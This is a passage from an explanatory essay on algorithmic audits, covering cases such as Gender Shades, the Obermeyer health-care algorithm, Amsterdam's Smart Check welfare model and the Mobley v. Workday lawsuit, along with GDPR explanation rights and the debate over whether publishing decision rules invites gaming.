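However, the same article notes that using a hiring tool without testing it also carries legal risk, and plaintiffs who sue can ask a court for the records. Secrecy mainly makes people less likely to suspect discrimination and sue.

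A safe harbour would probably persuade more employers to post bad results. But if it stopped applicants from using those results in court, it would remove one of the few consequences of a bad audit, because Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on one. A narrower protection could give employers a fixed period after posting a low ratio to repair or replace the tool, and let applicants use the results against employers that did neither.

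## Whether published audits change the systems they test

New York City's hiring law does not require employers to act on unfavorable audit results, so any pressure to fix a system has to come from elsewhere. Published audits of other systems have led to fixes, sometimes within months. But in most known cases the company was also cooperating with the auditors, or a court or minister could give orders, so it is hard to say how much publication achieved. A published audit can also do harm if people take it as proof that a faulty system works.

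### Gender Shades and its re-audit

The closest thing to a before-and-after test concerns software that classifies people in photographs as male or female. In May 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three such programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its program as Face++. They published the results in February 2018 as *Gender Shades*.

Their test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contained portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Women made up 44.6% of the faces, and people with darker skin 46.4%. In other face collections of the time, as few as 5.4% of the faces had darker skin, so a program could fail on most of those faces and still get a high overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru calculated separate error rates for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned men and women, and found that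 all three programs did worst on darker-skinned women.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error rate for all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
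| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions by then. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men were already close to zero and barely changed.

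These differences are too large to be due to luck in the choice of faces. Amazon's program misclassified about 85 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test set, while Megvii's misclassified about 11. The companies also couldn't train their programs on the test set, because the researchers had not released it to the public or to any company. A company could have collected its own official portraits, but it evidently did not need the test set to find out what to fix.

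The comparison does not prove that being named caused the improvement. Raji and Buolamwini did not choose the companies at random. They added Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed *Gender Shades*. Neither company has an error rate for 2017, so either could have started worse and improved just as much as the named companies. Their overall error rates in 2018 were similar to the named companies' rates in 2017, which ranged from 6.2% to 12.1%, as we would expect if only the named companies had felt pressure to improve. But Kairos also knew about the findings, and with only five companies, a difference in size or engineering staff could explain the result.

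The error rates also leave out photographs in which a program detected no face, so missing difficult faces would not count against it. The test covered only one task, on posed portraits. A company could improve its program's performance on that task without improving face recognition, which matches a face to an identity and can lead police to the wrong person.

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition programs. It found that many confused two different people (a false match) far more often when those people were Asian or African American than when they were white, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often. NIST still tests new programs and publishes their false match rates by sex, age and region of birth. The programs have become much more accurate overall, but many still have false match rates that differ widely between groups.

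### Repairs by other routes

In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm scored each patient by predicted cost of care. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have missed the problem.

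Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients on the list with sicker Black patients who had just missed it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%, which shows how large the disparity was. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write that a closer measure of need would have raised the share to 46.5%, but the gain was smaller when Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic illness.

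The researchers had contacted the vendor before they published. The vendor confirmed the disparity in its own national data and worked with them to test a new prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%. The experiment does not show how many hospitals later received a corrected version. The vendor's cooperation mattered because changing what an algorithm predicts means rebuilding it, which outsiders can't do.

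In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the program that cropped photos to fit the screen seemed to prefer white faces. Cropping a photo doesn't decide who gets a job or a loan, but Twitter handled the complaint unusually openly. Its researchers tested the program and in May 2021 published their code and results, which showed a modest preference for white people over Black people and a larger one for women over men. Twitter largely stopped using the program.

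That summer Twitter offered prizes to members of the public who found other biases in the program. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and showed that the program preferred people who looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. The contest found faults that the company had missed, but it cannot have caused the withdrawal, which came first. Such openness also lasts only as long as management wants it. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, notes that Twitter's ethics team did not survive Elon Musk's takeover.

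In the Netherlands, students affected by a fraud risk profile got money back. DUO, the agency that runs student finance, paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents, and from 2012 it used the profile to choose which of them to check for fraud. The profile used the student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, but not ethnicity. In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that almost all the accused students in the court cases they had examined had a migration background. DUO stopped using the profile, and the government commissioned investigations.

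In March 2024 the minister apologised after one of these investigations found indirect discrimination. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, published its analysis of the profile and later added results based on aggregate figures from the national statistics office, which let it compare students by origin without publishing anyone's record. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. Students did not each have to prove that the profile had discriminated against them, because the government accepted that the selection itself had been unlawful.

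The published analyses gave parliament and the minister evidence they could hardly dispute, but journalists had already got the profile suspended. The minister was also answerable to parliament for DUO, whereas no one is answerable in that way for a private employer. Even with that accountability, some students had waited more than ten years for their money.

### Which audits have consequences

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, searched more widely for audits that had led to change. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences, and examined well-known auditors in journalism, civil society, government, law and consulting. Only some audits had led to any of the consequences they counted, which ranged from press coverage to court orders. Journalists' audits had the most effect, while academic audits often had no clear effect.

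These findings are judgements based on public documents, and the study gives no success rates. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues examined only ProPublica and The Markup, two of the outlets best known for such work, so the comparison with hundreds of academic papers probably makes journalists' audits look more effective than they usually are. The study also leaves out changes that companies made without announcing them.

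The audits that led to change usually named a particular product and its maker, and made specific demands. Many academic audits did neither. Only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models or algorithms mention accountability. The successful auditors also tended to work with the people harmed, and many were prepared to go to court. In the United Kingdom, the legal non-profit Foxglove sued over an algorithm that the Home Office used to sort visa applications, and the Home Office stopped using it. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won a court order against algorithmic cuts to benefits for people with developmental disabilities.

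An audit of HireVue, a hiring software company, lacked these features. HireVue commissioned it from ORCAA, a consulting firm, and set the scope itself. The company later stopped using facial analysis to assess applicants, but only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the auditors' findings and said the audit was too general to support any particular demand.

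### How much publication contributes

To isolate the effect of publication, a researcher would have to give some companies their results privately and publish other companies' results. None of these cases comes close to that, but the timing of *Gender Shades* offers some evidence.

The researchers sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed, and told them when it would become public. The *New York Times* reported the named results on 9 February 2018. IBM released its new version two weeks after that article, 66 days after it received the paper. It had already shared improved results in time for the study's public launch, so it must have started work before the publicity began. Either the finding or the prospect of publication was enough to make IBM act.

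Microsoft and Megvii took 189 and 190 days to release their updates, so the press coverage may have influenced them. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors at once adds to the pressure, because none wants to be the only one that has not improved. The one-day gap between the two releases fits this explanation but could be a coincidence.

Facebook's civil rights audit shows that press attention can also achieve little. The company commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors' final report in July 2020 called some of its decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights", and newspapers covered the criticism widely. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* reports that Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, then promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but said the company would not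 make every change, and nobody could compel it to do so. The audit mainly concerned company policy, but the same problem arises when an algorithm's owner disagrees with the auditor, as Northpointe did when it rejected ProPublica's findings about COMPAS.

If a published audit finds a fault that is cheap to fix, such as one in a photo classifier, the company may fix it to avoid embarrassment. If the repair would be expensive or lose it customers, the company probably won't act unless a court, a regulator or a large buyer also puts pressure on it.

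### When an audit gives false assurance

Critics use "audit-washing" to describe an audit that lets an organisation claim credit for checking its system without fixing what is wrong. The German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, warns that a weak audit can even excuse the harms it was meant to reduce. It cites research by Chris Hoofnagle on the outside assessments that the Federal Trade Commission often requires of companies after privacy violations. These assessments measure a company against its own goals, and Hoofnagle found that good results had little to do with good privacy practices. One assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly during a period when courts had ruled against several of its services.

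Weak audit standards can worsen the problem that common standards are meant to fix. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined software that US forensic laboratories use on DNA samples, which often mix DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the sample fits two explanations: that the suspect contributed DNA to it, and that an unknown person did. Prosecutors can present the result as evidence in court.

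A laboratory must test how well the software works in its own facility before using it on real cases. ASB 018, a 2020 standard, sets requirements for these tests. Jin and colleagues call the tests audits, but they are closer to internal evaluations because each laboratory is checking a tool it wants to use.

Jin and colleagues found five reports, all on a program called STRmix, in the only central public repository they knew of. STRmix's developers say that 91 US laboratories use it, so there should be roughly 100 reports. Because three of the five reports predate the standard and only one claims to follow it, Jin and colleagues asked whether each could pass on a lenient reading, and found that all five could.

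Yet the tests did not cover much of what the standard was meant to ensure. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed DNA to the sample. In a test by New York City's laboratory, analysts underestimated that number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software wrongly excluded some people whose DNA was present. Two other laboratories gave the software the correct number, which an analyst can't know in a real case. In all five reports, the accuracy tests used only samples from one person, which are among the easiest to analyse.

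In the Maryland State Police laboratory's tests, the software wrongly pointed to up to 1.3% of the people whose DNA was absent and missed up to 16% of those whose DNA was present. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not said beforehand what error rate it would accept. In the five reports, the laboratory never used the failures it observed to rule out any type of DNA sample.

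Such limits can help a defendant. In two federal cases, judges excluded results from this kind of software because the samples fell outside the range in which the laboratory had shown the software to work. If a laboratory sets no limits, the defence cannot easily make that argument. Compliance may also count against the defendant. In another federal case, the court treated it as a reason to admit the evidence.

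The five reports may not be typical, and an official reviewer might read the standard more strictly. Two of the people who wrote the study often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, which gives them a professional interest in the subject. But anyone who doubts their reading can check it against the reports, which the laboratories published. The unpublished reports could be better or worse, and defendants elsewhere have to request them case by case.

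### Who does the work

The AI Now Institute objects more broadly that audits leave the job of proving harm to "those with the fewest resources", meaning outside researchers and the communities the systems affect. A law that gives researchers access to company data depends on enough of them having the time and money to use it. The company can still decide who qualifies as a researcher or object that a request is too burdensome. Asking affected people to take part in audits also takes up their time, and may help the company's reputation more than it helps them.

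*Gender Shades* is a partial answer, since a few researchers with ordinary customer access prompted three large companies to update their products. Anyone could test those programs, but an applicant can't send 1,270 test résumés through an employer's private hiring system, and the people it rejects usually can't afford to commission an audit. AI Now itself says that outside audits, including *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's, were pivotal in building campaigns against harmful AI. It mainly objects to governments relying on audits instead of setting firm rules.

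Publishing an audit's method and results makes the next audit cheaper, but it doesn't fund the first one. A regulator could require vendors to fund independent audits without letting them choose the auditor. Some uses may also deserve a ban, because an audit that only tests whether a system treats groups equally doesn't assess whether anyone should use it at all. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the system's objective and what alternatives they considered. They also want auditors to check whether affected people can correct their data, reach a responsible person and get a timely remedy.

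### Standards, responses and deadlines

Tighter standards could prevent some audit-washing. Jin and colleagues recommend replacing words such as "consider" and "address" with specific minimum tasks, and stating who must carry them out. A laboratory would have to write down which samples it intends to accept and what performance it considers acceptable, then test against those limits. Readers could then see when a laboratory had failed its own test, even if the standard did not set the same error rate for everyone.

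They also suggest involving people such as defence lawyers in writing the standard, because the laboratories that use it have an interest in keeping it flexible. Three of the five reports could pass ASB 018 even though they were written before it, so the standard seems to have required little that laboratories were not already doing.

Better audits will change a system only if someone acts on the findings. A law could require the vendor or deployer to publish a response to each finding, saying what it will change and by when, or why it disagrees. The response may only be a refusal, as it was in the audit of New York City's chatbot, but it would give a regulator or a court a definite position to question.

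Computer security offers a model for disclosure deadlines. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it a fixed period to respond, and then publishes the flaw even if the company has not fixed it. *Gender Shades* followed much the same procedure. But the people affected by the flaw don't know about it during that period, and Verma and colleagues point out that audits of systems already in use can let harm continue while the owners work on a remedy. If a system decides on benefits or bail, a regulator might reasonably suspend it while the vendor repairs it.

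A deadline works best when the vendor can fix the fault in a new version, but it might also encourage the vendor to fix only what the audit measured. When the system's objective is wrong, as with the health-care algorithm, the deployer may have to stop using the system or have it rebuilt.

Someone other than the vendor should then repeat the test on cases the vendor has not seen. IBM tested its new version on a similar set of faces and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the rate was 17% in Raji and Buolamwini's re-audit.

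## What affected people can do with published material

A published audit describes groups, so a refused applicant also needs an explanation of the decision in her case. EU law gives her a right to one in many situations, and US law does so in fewer. Group figures are more useful to people who sue together or who can put pressure on an elected official.

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court documents as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, her credit score was good. To get such a refusal reversed, an applicant has to know that a system assessed her, learn why it reached its result, show that the reason was wrong or unlawful,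 and reach someone who can change the decision.

### Finding out that a system was used

CK knew that she had failed a credit check, but many people never learn that software assessed them. The students who searched for notices about hiring software in New York found very few.

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets anyone ask an organisation whether it holds data about them, get a copy, and find out whether it makes fully automated decisions about them. The organisation normally has a month to answer. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to tell people when those systems make or help make decisions about them.

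An applicant can learn from a published audit or register entry which tool an organisation uses, and so what to ask about. She needs the organisation's own records to find out whether the tool assessed her application, because it may not have been in use when she applied. Workday's customers can switch off its AI features, for example, and Amsterdam tried out a welfare algorithm for only a few months in 2023.

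### Learning the reason

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

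Most credit agencies could have escaped this duty because of the word "solely", since they only supply a score and another company makes the decision. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the judgment did not settle how much the agency then has to explain.

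An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about its automated credit assessment, or at least a proper reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the judgment of 27 February 2025 requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her personal data it used and how. One suitable way is to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

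A satisfactory explanation might therefore tell an applicant that the agency used her age, her address history and her payment record, that two late payments counted against her, and that she would have passed with only one. She could check the late payments against her bank statements. The court ruled that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, so a company that published its whole model would still have to give CK an explanation.

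A person affected by a decision can use published material to judge the explanation she is given. If an audit's method lists a model input that the explanation leaves out, she can ask about it. She can also ask why the explanation gives late payments as the main reason when the audit found that they hardly affect the score.

Companies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. According to the CJEU, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The applicant may still receive only part of the information, and other people refused by the same system may learn nothing from her case.

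Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a human made with the help of AI. If a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III as the basis for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The article has exceptions, including for critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

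It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and that the Omnibus's delay for high-risk systems covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. A court may have to decide. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

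In the United States, federal law requires lenders to tell rejected loan applicants the main reasons for the decision. Job applicants get something comparable mainly when the employer relied on a consumer report, such as a background check. That is why the applicants suing Eightfold argue that its scores are consumer reports.

### Showing that the reason was wrong or unlawful

Some reasons given for a decision are factually wrong. For example, an agency may have confused two people with the same name or recorded a debt that the applicant has paid. The applicant can prove the error with her own documents and demand a correction under Article 16 of the GDPR. A published audit adds little to this, although one that shows a high rate of matching errors might persuade an official to take her complaint seriously.

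Other reasons for a decision are accurate but unlawful. An employer's tool might count gaps in employment against applicants, which could disadvantage women who have taken time off to raise children. An explanation given to one applicant can show that a gap counted, but only results for many applicants can show how often this happens to women and to men.

In the invented hiring example from the start, the tool rejected 65 of the 100 applicants in group B. At group A's rate it would have rejected 50, so group B lost 15 interviews. If the two groups are equally qualified, that is good evidence of a problem, but nobody can tell from the figures which 15 of the 65 would have got an interview. If the gap is the only thing wrong with the tool, each rejected applicant had only a 15 in 65 chance, or 23%, of being one of them. An applicant who has to show that she would probably have been chosen for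 an interview can't do so with this figure alone.

In the opinion article *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) argues that people whom an algorithm rejects rarely see the score, so the burden of proof falls on the party with the least information. This is often true in practice, but EU discrimination law partly corrects it. If a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, the European Court of Justice applied this idea to an opaque pay system. The court held that if employees cannot tell how their employer calculates pay, and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

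A published selection rate could serve the same purpose as the average wages in Danfoss. It might oblige the employer to explain itself, though it would not prove the applicant's claim. She needs figures for the tool, job and group in her case, which pooled audits often don't provide.

### Suing as a group

Derek Mobley's age discrimination case against Workday shows how people who sue together can use group figures. In a collective action under the US age discrimination law, people must choose to join. The court first decides whether the potential members are similar enough to receive notice of the case. After the two sides exchange evidence, the defendant usually asks the court to break up the group (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

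Judge Lin allowed notice in May 2025 because the plaintiffs shared the same main question, whether Workday's AI recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action* summarises her reasoning. Mobley had plausibly alleged a single policy, the use of that system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The plaintiffs did not have to prove at that stage that each of them would have got a particular job.

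Workday objected that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that if so, this was because Mobley had plausibly accused Workday of discriminating against a great many applicants, and that the group's size was no reason to keep them uninformed. According to the radio station KCCR, people could join if they had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were 40 or older at the time. They had until 7 March 2026. Some people probably first learned from the lawsuit's notice, not from an audit, that software might have screened them.

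The claim has survived one challenge to its legal basis. In January 2026, HR Dive reports, Workday argued that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had ruled that way, but the California district court hearing Mobley's case had ruled the opposite in 2017. If Workday had won this argument, the applicants would have had to show intent, and even perfect statistics about the software's effects would not have been enough. On 6 March 2026, Judge Lin ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed very little.

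The age claim and Workday's request to break up the group are still pending, with a hearing due in March 2027. A published audit with results by age and employer might have shown, before anyone sued, whether the software disadvantages older applicants. But the more than 15,000 people who joined could not have used it to find out whether the software had rated their own applications.

### Reaching someone who can reverse the decision

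When a company makes a fully automated decision about someone because a contract requires it or because the person agreed, Article 22 entitles them to have a human step in, to give their view and to contest the result. Finding the right human is often difficult. In CK's case, the credit agency had the explanation, but only the phone operator could offer her a contract. If the agency had corrected its assessment, she would still have had to go back to the operator.

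Her legal victory did not get her the contract either. The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, and its ruling took from 2022 to 2025. Most people would give up long before that over a €10 phone contract. They can instead complain to a data protection authority, which costs nothing, and a published audit can strengthen the complaint by showing that other people have the same problem. The authority can order the company to change its practice, but the change may come too late for the person who complained.

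With public bodies, people can also put pressure on the politicians in charge. Amsterdam tried to build a fair system for detecting incorrect welfare applications, consulted the people the system would affect, and opened much of its work to outsiders.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which new welfare applications need investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and make unannounced home visits, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city hoped the algorithm would send them fewer people and select those people more accurately.

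The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender or nationality. Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using a method that adds up each characteristic's contribution so that staff can see what raised a score.

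Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, 15 people who represented welfare recipients and their advocates. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, recalled that they wanted to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that the system affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also objected to the use of year of birth as a risk factor and to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

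The city dropped age and other variables that could lead to discrimination, but continued with the project. The council had understood enough of the material to change the model. However, it mainly objected to using an algorithm at all, and improving the model could not resolve that objection.

Two months later the city tested its first version and found heavy bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* publishes these figures, among others:

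| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse, while the last shows that a flag was more often wrong for Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, the conclusion depends on the measure. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A non-Dutch applicant would learn from the table that a third of flags on people like her were mistaken, but she would have to look at her own file to find out whether hers was.

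To correct the bias, the city weighted past cases in the training data differently depending on the applicant's nationality. In tests, this nearly removed the difference between people with Western and non-Western nationalities, but it increased one of the gaps between full-time parents and others. The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

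Lighthouse Reports found that in the pilot, the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the right applications. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Any claim of improvement is hard to check because, according to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the first screening by caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two directly.

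Lighthouse could examine the system because the city released the code and documentation in response to a public records request. The city also gave the journalists several versions of the model, which they used to see how it would score a hypothetical applicant. Data protection law barred the city from releasing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them counts for eight groupings by age, gender, citizenship and parenthood. The journalists found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city had not tested for. But they had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

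In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said that such a biased algorithm would have been hard to justify and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Lighthouse and its partners published their investigation in June 2025, so it cannot have caused the decision. The decision depended on the city having tested its own system, expecting to discuss the results in public, and having a politician who would have to defend them. An independent adviser, Hans de Zwart, had also urged the city to stop. The city estimated that it had spent about €535,000.

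People on welfare got what their Participation Council had asked for, but the city also went back to its old system. The city's own tests had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times, and the Participation Council no longer exists.

Anyone can still read about Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, in an entry called *Researchworthiness* that the city last changed in September 2025. The entry lists the system as "out of use" and describes the data and the stages of human review. But it still includes the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and chooses cases better than staff do, and it contains no pilot results. Someone the model flagged in 2023 would therefore get a more favourable picture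 of it than the city had when it ended the project.

### How well users can audit a ranking

In Amsterdam, city staff explained the system to welfare recipients. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, studied what users find when they examine a system themselves. They ran three workshops in late 2025 with 21 people, recruited on a university campus and paid £40 each. The participants judged search results rather than decisions about people, but a recruiter with a ranked list of applicants has a similar task.

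In each workshop, participants searched a copy of Wikipedia for "famous doctor", first with a program that matches keywords and then with a neural model that takes account of meaning. On a standard measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, the keyword program scored 0.09 and the neural model scored 1. Participants liked the neural model's results but noticed that most of the doctors were men and many were European. They also asked where the articles came from and what standards the program used to rank them.

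The participants then got an interface with more information and filters, including a button meant to make the results fairer. The filters helped them see bias but not deal with its source. One participant compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Participants wanted ways to report harmful results and have them corrected. CK wanted much the same from her credit agency.

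For the last task, the researchers had tampered with the results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. They added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of an unrelated biography, which moved it from 17th place into the top five. Participants saw only five results and knew they were there to audit the system, but they accepted the ranking until the organisers prompted them several times to look more closely.

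Rezk and colleagues conclude that the model's earlier good results had made people less critical. That is plausible, but no comparison group saw the altered results first, so the participants may just have been reading quickly. Most of them also had some familiarity with research, since the groups consisted largely of students and university staff. An expert audit that counted men and women in the results could also have found the imbalance among the doctors. The workshops are therefore stronger evidence of what users want to know than of their ability to find problems that experts would miss.

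### When people adapt to a published rule

Opponents of publication fear cases like the altered biography. Earlier research had described the words that could fool this type of model, and anyone who read it could use them. If lenders, employers and welfare offices reveal how they judge people, applicants may change what the system measures without changing what the organisation cares about.

Economists and computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. The organisation chooses a rule, people see it, and each person decides whether it is worth changing their data to pass. In a simple version, an applicant has a credit score of s, the lender approves scores of at least t, and a trick adds 20 points. The applicant uses the trick if

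s < t ≤ s + 20 and the loan is worth more to her than the trick costs.

A borrower might raise her credit score without reducing her total debt by borrowing money from a relative for a week and paying off a credit card before the agency calculates the score.

Suppose a lender knows that people with true scores of 600 or more usually repay and that people with lower true scores too often do not. It publishes 600 as its cut-off. Of every 100 applicants, 80 are willing and able to use the trick.

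| True score | Applicants | Approved if nobody uses the trick, cut-off 600 | Approved after the lender publishes the cut-off of 600 | Approved after the lender publishes a new cut-off of 620 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580–599 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 600–619 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 620 or more | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

After the lender publishes the cut-off, it approves 80 people who are too risky. When it notices the losses, it raises the cut-off to 620. Nobody with a true score below 600 can now reach it. But people with true scores from 600 to 619 now have to use the trick to get a loan they deserved anyway, and the 20 honest people in that group are refused.

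Those 20 may not be a random sample, because people without a relative who can lend them money will find the trick harder. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan showed in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019) that a lender that guards against manipulation can wrongly reject good applicants from a group that finds it harder to adapt. Publishing a rule can therefore hurt the people it is supposed to help.

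### What secrecy would achieve

This argument depends on the 20 points being fake. If applicants pay off their cards from their wages and keep their debts low, their scores rise because they have become better borrowers. If all 80 people in the lowest group do this and then repay as reliably as people who started at 600, the lender gains 80 good customers and has no reason to raise the cut-off. The lender can check whether the improvement is real by comparing the repayments of people whose scores rose recently with those of people who had the same score all along.

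Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that harmful gaming is possible in fewer situations than companies suggest. It requires an applicant to be able to change something the system measures, with reasonable effort or expense, without changing the quality it is meant to indicate. Much of the information Smart Check used would not meet these conditions. Welfare applicants can't erase earlier benefits or past addresses from official records, so publishing the list of characteristics gave them little they could use to game the system.

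Secrecy also rarely keeps everyone equally ignorant. Brokers, former employees and applicants with well-placed friends learn how a lender decides and can use the trick, while others do not know it exists. Suppose the lender in the example keeps its new cut-off of 620 secret. An applicant with a true score of 610 has heard from a friend that 600 is enough, so she submits her application as it is. The lender refuses her, although it chose 620 on the assumption that people like her would add 20 points.

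*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme and colleagues, 2021) models people who cannot see a decision rule and guess it from other people's results. It defines the "price of opacity" as the number of extra errors the organisation makes by hiding the rule instead of publishing it. The paper identifies conditions under which this price is positive, and its experiments with data from the lending platform Prosper show that it can be large. A lender that has already adjusted its rule to allow for applicants gaming it can therefore harm both itself and its applicants by keeping the rule secret. Secrecy does not always make decisions worse, because the effect depends on what people guess and how the organisation has prepared for their response.

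An auditor can publish an audit without revealing the decision rule. For example, an applicant cannot learn how to lower her score from Smart Check's error rates by nationality. If an audit method lists the inputs and the cut-off, and there is a real danger that applicants will game them, the auditor could share those details only with regulators and vetted researchers.

An individual explanation is more useful than published material to someone who wants to game the system. If CK learns that she would have passed with one fewer late payment, she knows what to change, and a website that collected a thousand such explanations could work out much of the formula. A company can cite this risk when it claims a trade secret before the authority or court, but it would then have to show the actual rule to someone who can judge whether applicants could fake what the rule measures.

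## Publishing data about people

An outsider needs the records behind an audit to check it fully, but those records describe people. Removing names does not reliably prevent those people from being identified, and stronger privacy protection can hide the discrimination an auditor is looking for. An organisation can usually publish counts for large groups safely. It should normally show individual records only to approved outsiders, on terms that it does not set alone.

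### Why removing names is not enough

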